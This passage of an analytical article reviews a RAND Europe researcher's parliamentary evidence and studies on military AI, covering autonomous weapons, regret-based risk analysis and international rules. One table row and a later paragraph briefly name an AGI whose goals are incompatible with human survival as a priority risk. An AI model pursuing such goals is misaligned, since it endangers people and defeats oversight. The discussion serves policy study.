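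The comparison works better for Britain's role than for the rules. A missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track, whereas a change to a weapon's software may leave no outward sign. The record in space is not very encouraging either, since the UN working group Black cited ended in September 2023, a few months after the hearing, without agreeing on a final report. Payne also expected the gap between Britain and the United States to widen, which could make it harder for Britain to remain credible.

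The committee ended by asking each witness for one recommendation to the government. Black said Britain should define the "two, three, four or five things" it wants to be really good at, lead in those, and accept that it will not lead elsewhere. It would then offer those strengths to its allies. This resembles his team's advice on space, that the MOD should own only the capabilities it really needs to own. He did not say what should be on the list, which is the most contentious part. Payne had been more specific earlier, suggesting that Britain might want its own quantum computing, a national foundation model (a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses) and specialist AI for intelligence.

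The others had different priorities. Dear wanted the MOD to move 6 per cent of its budget into emerging technologies every year. Payne wanted a second way of delivering nuclear weapons, in case AI made submarines more vulnerable, and also favoured a public commission on AI. Bowman wanted more trials in realistic conditions.

### Criticism and the government's reply

Drone Wars UK's *The arms race towards autonomous weapons* criticised the session for its "pro-industry view". The group said the witnesses preferred incentives to regulation and assumed that nobody could stop AI, but it credited them with some positive suggestions for reducing the risk of an arms race.

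This reasonably describes parts of the hearing, but it fits Black less well than some of the others. Bowman doubted that regulation was necessary, while Black asked for a new kind of regulation and said the government needed sticks as well as carrots to influence companies. But Black seemed to assume that military AI would keep advancing and that Britain should take part. RAND Europe also does much of its work for the MOD, so he was not a complete outsider. A campaigner for a ban would have pressed the panel on whether armed forces should have these weapons at all.

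The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. The committee called for human control at every stage of a weapon's life, a swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. In its summary, *Aspiration vs reality*, it criticised the government for failing to live up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible".

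The committee's views resembled Black's evidence in several ways. It wanted operators to understand the limitations of their weapons and be able to override them. It also called for methods to counter enemy autonomous weapons and warned that commercial drones and widely available software could help non-state groups build their own. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the MOD agreed that training was essential, with a slight qualification about how much technical detail operators need. It also gave much the same example as Black, that an engagement at sea might justify more autonomy than one in a complex urban environment.

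None of this establishes that he influenced either document. The committee's conclusions on these points, as the government reprinted them, do not name any witnesses. Ship defence is a standard example, Payne used it in the same session, and the MOD already had a policy of adapting human involvement to the context. The committee's call for "deterrence by denial" against non-state groups is closer to what Dear said. Black seems more likely to have supported ideas that several people already shared than to have supplied new ones.

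The government's position on the law ended up closer to Black and Dear's than to the committee's. It maintained that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, and it refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons because campaigners might use one as the starting point for a ban. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) called even the committee's report "hardly radical". By contrast, Lord Houghton, a committee member who had questioned Black's panel about human control, asked the minister in April 2024 not to let "undue caution" hold back progress, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

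### Later hearings and press articles

Black's next hearings were mostly about space. In May 2025 he appeared before the UK Engagement with Space Committee with Bleddyn Bowen, a space politics specialist at Durham University. The committee later asked ministers to treat current spending on space as a minimum. In the *Government response to the UK Engagement with Space Committee report*, ministers cited an 8 per cent rise in the core civil space budget for 2025/26 and another £2.8 billion over the following four years. In November 2025 Black and Peter Hays of George Washington University discussed Britain's relationship with the United States in space before the International Relations and Defence Committee.

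On 15 July, he gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on science diplomacy, the use of scientific cooperation and expertise in foreign policy. He appeared with Pia Hüsch, who researches cyber security and technology at RUSI, in the inquiry's first evidence session. In 2023 he had argued on a related subject, saying that technical knowledge could earn Britain a place in international negotiations. The committee's eventual report was titled *Science diplomacy: Sovereignty, strategy and the global race*, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*.

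Black has written in the press about autonomy as a practical problem for Russia. In a Kyiv Independent opinion article, "Putin's drone strategy shows the cracks in Russia's war machine", he called the loss of the S-70 drone an unforced error at a time when Russia was already short of soldiers, ammunition, artillery and aircraft.

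## Research on military AI from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, eleven months after Black's evidence to the Lords on AI weapons, the MOD and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked RAND Europe to study how military AI might affect international security. Most existing research dealt either with military tactics or with civilian subjects such as AI safety. The departments wanted to know about deterrence, escalation and the balance of power, partly to prepare Britain's position in international talks. Black led the study, and the results came out that September in *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024), by Black, Eken and colleagues.

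### A four-week study

The team had four weeks and used RAND's library to compile a list of 1,500 sources, from which it chose about 200 to review. The review covered nine countries' approaches to regulating military AI, including those of China, Russia and Israel. The researchers also interviewed 54 officials and experts for up to an hour each and used material from seven workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries.

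The team gathered a lot of evidence for a month's work, but it is less independent than it looks. The team described the seven events as external, but Black spoke at two of them and RAND co-hosted a third. He also gave evidence to both inquiries. The interviewees included Payne and Dear, his fellow witnesses at the Lords hearing, and people from several companies that sell to armed forces. For example, the team cited an interview with Adarga, which sells AI software to defence customers, to support its claim that AI tools could help the MOD do more with limited resources. That may well be true, but Adarga has a commercial interest in saying so. The team listed no Russian or Chinese organisations among its interviewees, so its account of Britain's main rivals depended mostly on published sources.

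The authors acknowledged that the deadline had limited their evidence and how much they could test their ideas, and they offered the findings as a starting point for further research. The government published RAND's study on its website in October as an "independent report", although both departments had reviewed a draft.

### How AI could change a country's position

The team defined strategic advantage as being more likely than others to achieve one's objectives in a contest, crisis or conflict. It then divided AI's effects on a country into those on its "potential" and those on its "propensity". Potential is what the country has to work with: its society, economy, defence organisations and military forces. Propensity is how well it turns those resources into results. Two countries might have equally good programmers and computers, but if one takes six years to buy software, it will get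 much less out of those resources.

AI could raise a country's potential by making its economy more productive or letting the same number of soldiers operate more drones. It could also lower that potential, for instance if automation causes mass unemployment or hostile states use fake videos to damage public trust. Propensity depends on making a strategy, coordinating the people who carry it out, and sending signals that other countries interpret correctly. AI could help officials analyse intelligence and compare options. But AI systems may be biased or fail in unfamiliar conditions, and a government that exaggerates its progress in AI may frighten a rival into preparing for war.

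The framework also covers three kinds of change in the international system. AI could change who has influence, for instance by strengthening technology companies or terrorist groups. It could put pressure on international law and institutions. And it could change how countries deal with one another, from forming alliances to fighting a nuclear war. The team considered superpowers, middle powers and small states separately. It thought middle powers such as Britain were in an awkward position because they were too small to develop every kind of military AI but large enough to want a say in the rules.

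These effects can feed into each other. In one of the team's examples, weak growth limits British spending on AI, authoritarian states take the lead, and hostile groups use AI to spread disinformation in Britain. The resulting turmoil hinders climate policy, and conflicts driven by climate change then disrupt supply chains and weaken growth further. Each step is plausible, but nobody estimated how strong the links were, and a chain of five weak links would have little overall effect.

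The discussion of how long an advantage might last is more useful. Black and colleagues noted that Britain and the United States have had better technology in every war they have fought since 1945, but did not win every war, even though they won most of the battles. Countries can also copy commercial AI quickly, as Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's tactics with commercial drones. Both points weaken the case for rushing to be first, at least with commercial technology. The team thought a lead in specialised military software might last longer, because the algorithms are secret and hard to work out from outside.

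### The ten priorities

The team picked ten issues for governments to address urgently. The examples in this table come from different parts of the study.

| Level | Priority issue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National | Economic disruption and warfare | Fake videos disrupt a financial market |
| National | Information manipulation | False information skews a military decision in a crisis |
| National | Defence productivity, mass and lethality | Autonomous systems let a force field more equipment |
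| International, by actor | Erosion of the rules-based order and its institutions | Countries adopt conflicting legal views of military AI |
| International, by actor | AI-enabled repression and its export | China sells surveillance systems to other governments |
| International, by actor | Empowerment of non-state actors | Terrorists use AI to help acquire a biological weapon |
| International, by conflict | Offence–defence balance | Cheap drones in large numbers threaten expensive ships |
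| International, by conflict | Escalation | A state strikes first because it fears losing its forces |
| International, by conflict | Nuclear deterrence | An AI system targets nuclear command and control |
| Wider trend | "Prospects for AGI and non-alignment" | An AGI has goals incompatible with human survival |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed human ability across a broad range of tasks. "Non-alignment" here means that an AGI's goals differ from those of humans, not that a country stays out of alliances.

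Black and colleagues considered information manipulation, non-state actors, the three conflict issues and AGI potentially the most serious of the ten issues. They did not estimate how likely any of the ten was. They looked for themes in the interviews and literature, and chose issues that could do significant harm fairly soon or catastrophic harm later. The list therefore partly reflects what experts were worried about in spring 2024. It also groups dangers with a more productive defence ministry, which is mainly an opportunity.

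### Why minimise regret?

Conventional risk analysis multiplies the probability of an event by its impact. The team thought this worked well only when analysts were confident in both numbers, which they weren't for military AI. At least initially, it saw more promise in methods that minimise regret across a wide range of plausible futures. These include robust decision making and assumption-based planning, which Black had already reviewed in his work on command and control.

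Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. In an invented example, a ministry can field an AI system quickly, with a result of 10 if the system works and −20 if it fails, or in stages, with a result of 6 if it works and −2 if it fails.

| Choice | If it works | If it fails | Expected value at a 10% chance of failure | Largest regret |
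|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Field quickly | 10 | −20 | 7 | 18 |
| Field in stages | 6 | −2 | 5.2 | 4 |

At a 10 per cent chance of failure, the expected value of speed is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7, which is higher than the expected value of stages, 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 2, or 5.2. But stages have the smaller maximum regret, because a ministry that goes slowly is 4 worse off than it could have been if the system works, while one that rushes is 18 worse off if the system fails.

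Proceeding in stages also has the higher expected value once the chance of failure passes about 18 per cent. If engineers know that the chance is 10 per cent, the ministry has a good reason to go quickly. If their estimates range from 5 to 40 per cent, expected value gives no clear answer, and avoiding the worst mistake makes more sense.

However, the answer depends on which futures the analysts include. They might add one in which war breaks out before the staged programme is complete, with the quick system scoring 10 and the staged one −15. The largest regret from staging would then be 25, and the rule would favour the quick system. Minimising the largest regret also ignores probability, so a single very unlikely scenario can determine the result. Robust decision making reduces this problem but does not remove it.

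Black and colleagues recommended these methods but did not have time to use them, so they did not calculate regret for any of the ten priorities. They advised the government to do a proper assessment and keep it up to date.

### AGI and the argument about existential risk

In 2024 the team described AGI as a long-term goal of many research programmes but "largely theoretical at this point". That description is now out of date. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People may still disagree about whether any system meets the team's definition of AGI, but governments can no longer treat it as distant or theoretical.

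The team put AGI on its priority list anyway, which is a good argument for its approach. An analyst who multiplied a very small probability by an enormous impact could have justified almost any ranking, depending on the probability used. The team selected issues for their possible impact and the time needed to prepare, so it could keep AGI on the list without having to predict when it would arrive.

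It also called the choice between dealing with present harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, and dealing with threats to human survival a "false dichotomy". Black and colleagues argued that large governments and technology companies have enough money and attention for both, and that work on smaller problems can help with larger ones. For instance, an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems could build some of the trust that rival powers would need to negotiate about AGI.

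The second reason is stronger than the first. The dichotomy may be false in principle, but officials still have to make trade-offs because attention is limited even in large governments. A ministry with ten AI specialists has to choose what they work on, and according to the same study, more than 50 international AI initiatives were a burden on any country's diplomats. Some near-term goals may also make the long-term problem worse, since competition to adopt AI faster could leave less time to make it safe.

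### Adopting, restricting and negotiating

The first of the team's three groups of proposals is for Britain and its allies to adopt military AI faster, but responsibly. The team suggested buying software that does 60 to 80 per cent of the job and improving it with feedback from users. It also wanted ministries to cut older programmes to make room, and to protect society against AI accidents and attacks. It admitted that earlier government attempts to make defence purchasing more agile had failed because of short-termism, internal opposition and inertia.

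The second group would make it harder for terrorists and hostile states to benefit from military AI. Computer chips, electricity and skilled people are easier to track than software. Governments could restrict chip exports or look for unusual energy use that might reveal a hidden computing centre. They could also corrupt an opponent's training data or persuade an enemy commander to stop trusting an AI system that still works.

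The third group concerns international rules. Black and colleagues saw little immediate prospect of a global treaty, so they proposed starting with dialogue, voluntary norms and smaller agreements. Countries might signal during a crisis how much autonomy their uncrewed vehicles have, or avoid jamming an opponent's vehicles so that those vehicles can still contact a human. Nuclear powers could agree to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Over time, governments would combine the many existing initiatives into a stronger system. The team drew this gradual approach from earlier arms control, including the space diplomacy Black had described to the Lords. They also warned that real progress might come only after a disaster or a near miss, as when the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 led to a partial nuclear test ban the following year.

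The team hoped its proposals would reinforce each other, with military strength giving Britain more influence in negotiations, but they do not fit together that easily. A government that discovers someone has been corrupting its training data will probably be less willing to share information about its AI. Making a commander distrust a warning system could help in a war but be very dangerous in a nuclear crisis. The team called the balance "a delicate dance" but did not say which measures a government should give up when they conflict.

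Their proposals on AGI were less detailed than those on weapons. They recommended studying the risks further, testing models, and seeking agreement with allies and competitors on common rules for research, but did not specify what those rules would forbid.

### Is "AI" too vague a term?

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argued that people should largely remove the term "AI" from debates about military technology. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, recommend targets, steer drones, plan logistics and do paperwork, so a criticism of one system may not apply to another. For example, a facial recognition system may identify the wrong person, while the concern with a drone swarm is whether anyone can control it. Wood and colleagues listed "Black et al. (2024)" among works that use "AI" in a diffuse and imprecise way.

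This is most likely *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, the obvious match by subject, though Black was first author of other publications that year. The charge is slightly awkward because Black's team had made the same complaint, warning that debates suffered from "imprecision and conflation" between different types of AI. The team distinguished narrow systems that do one task from broader ones and from AGI. Even that classification was not very tidy, because the team wrote that broad AI would fall short of "sentience" or human performance, which confuses what a system can do with whether it can feel anything.

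The criticism is fair for other parts of the study. Its tables list "AI" as driving growth, boosting productivity or intensifying inequality, often without identifying a system that would do so. Preventing accidental escalation requires knowing whether the danger comes from a drone that fires too early or a chatbot that gives a minister bad advice, because the remedies differ.

But some of the vagueness was deliberate. The team wanted a framework that would not become obsolete when language models such as ChatGPT did, and some questions are about AI in general. Export controls on advanced chips, for instance, affect many kinds of system at once. Both teams also compare AI to electricity and the combustion engine. Wood and colleagues conclude from this that people should discuss particular uses, whereas Black's team concluded that governments needed an overview of the whole subject. A government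 probably needs both, but it cannot write a rule about human control or testing from the overview alone.

### Black's later articles

Black's later publications on the subject are in his own name, so they are better evidence of his personal views. In *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, Black (2025) rejected another false dichotomy, between ethics and military advantage. The RAF printed the three-page article in its annual, which it publishes to "explain and promote" its role to policy makers, industry and others, according to the RAF's website.

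Black discussed the MOD's five principles for military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. On responsibility, he argued that asking whether a human is "in the loop" is too simple. In Ukraine, several people and AI tools may contribute to one decision, which helps commanders but could spread responsibility so widely that nobody in particular holds it. He asked who designed and approved the whole process, and who answers for it when it goes wrong.

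Black also argued against waiting for fully explainable AI. He pointed out that air forces already trust hundreds of thousands of people whose minds are a "black box", after training them and giving them rules. A pilot can be as hard to read as a neural network, but different pilots tend to make different mistakes, while a thousand drones running the same software may all make the same one. An enemy who finds the flaw can exploit it in all of them.

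He mainly argued that responsible AI earns trust and that armed forces can fully exploit only systems they trust. He added that democracies have an ethical duty to move quickly, because otherwise less scrupulous countries could gain an advantage and force everyone into a "race to the bottom" on standards. But a rival may respond to a faster British programme by cutting corners.

The article was less cautious on this point than the study Black led in 2024. It called Russia, China, Iran and North Korea reckless and authoritarian powers. The earlier study said it was unclear whether adversaries would use military AI in fundamentally different ways, or whether lower ethical standards would give them a decisive advantage. It also found some evidence that countries overestimate their rivals' progress. The change may reflect the article's readership and length, since it was written for an air force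 and its three pages left little room for qualifications.

Black returned to AGI, which the 2025 article did not discuss, in a chapter for *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a book edited by Max Rangeley and Nicholas Fairfax. Fairfax sat on the Lords committee that had questioned Black in 2023, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online.

The abstract of Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, covers much of the same ground as the 2024 study, including the offence–defence balance, non-state actors and the need for talent, data and computing power. It also lists the danger of an escalating race for advanced AI or AGI. The 2024 study's heading for AGI emphasised the system's own goals, while the 2026 abstract focuses on the countries competing to build it. The two dangers are related, because a government that fears losing the race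 has a reason to test its systems less. Black proposes combining responsible adoption with military and diplomatic efforts to manage the competition. The abstract does not mention any limit on developing AGI.
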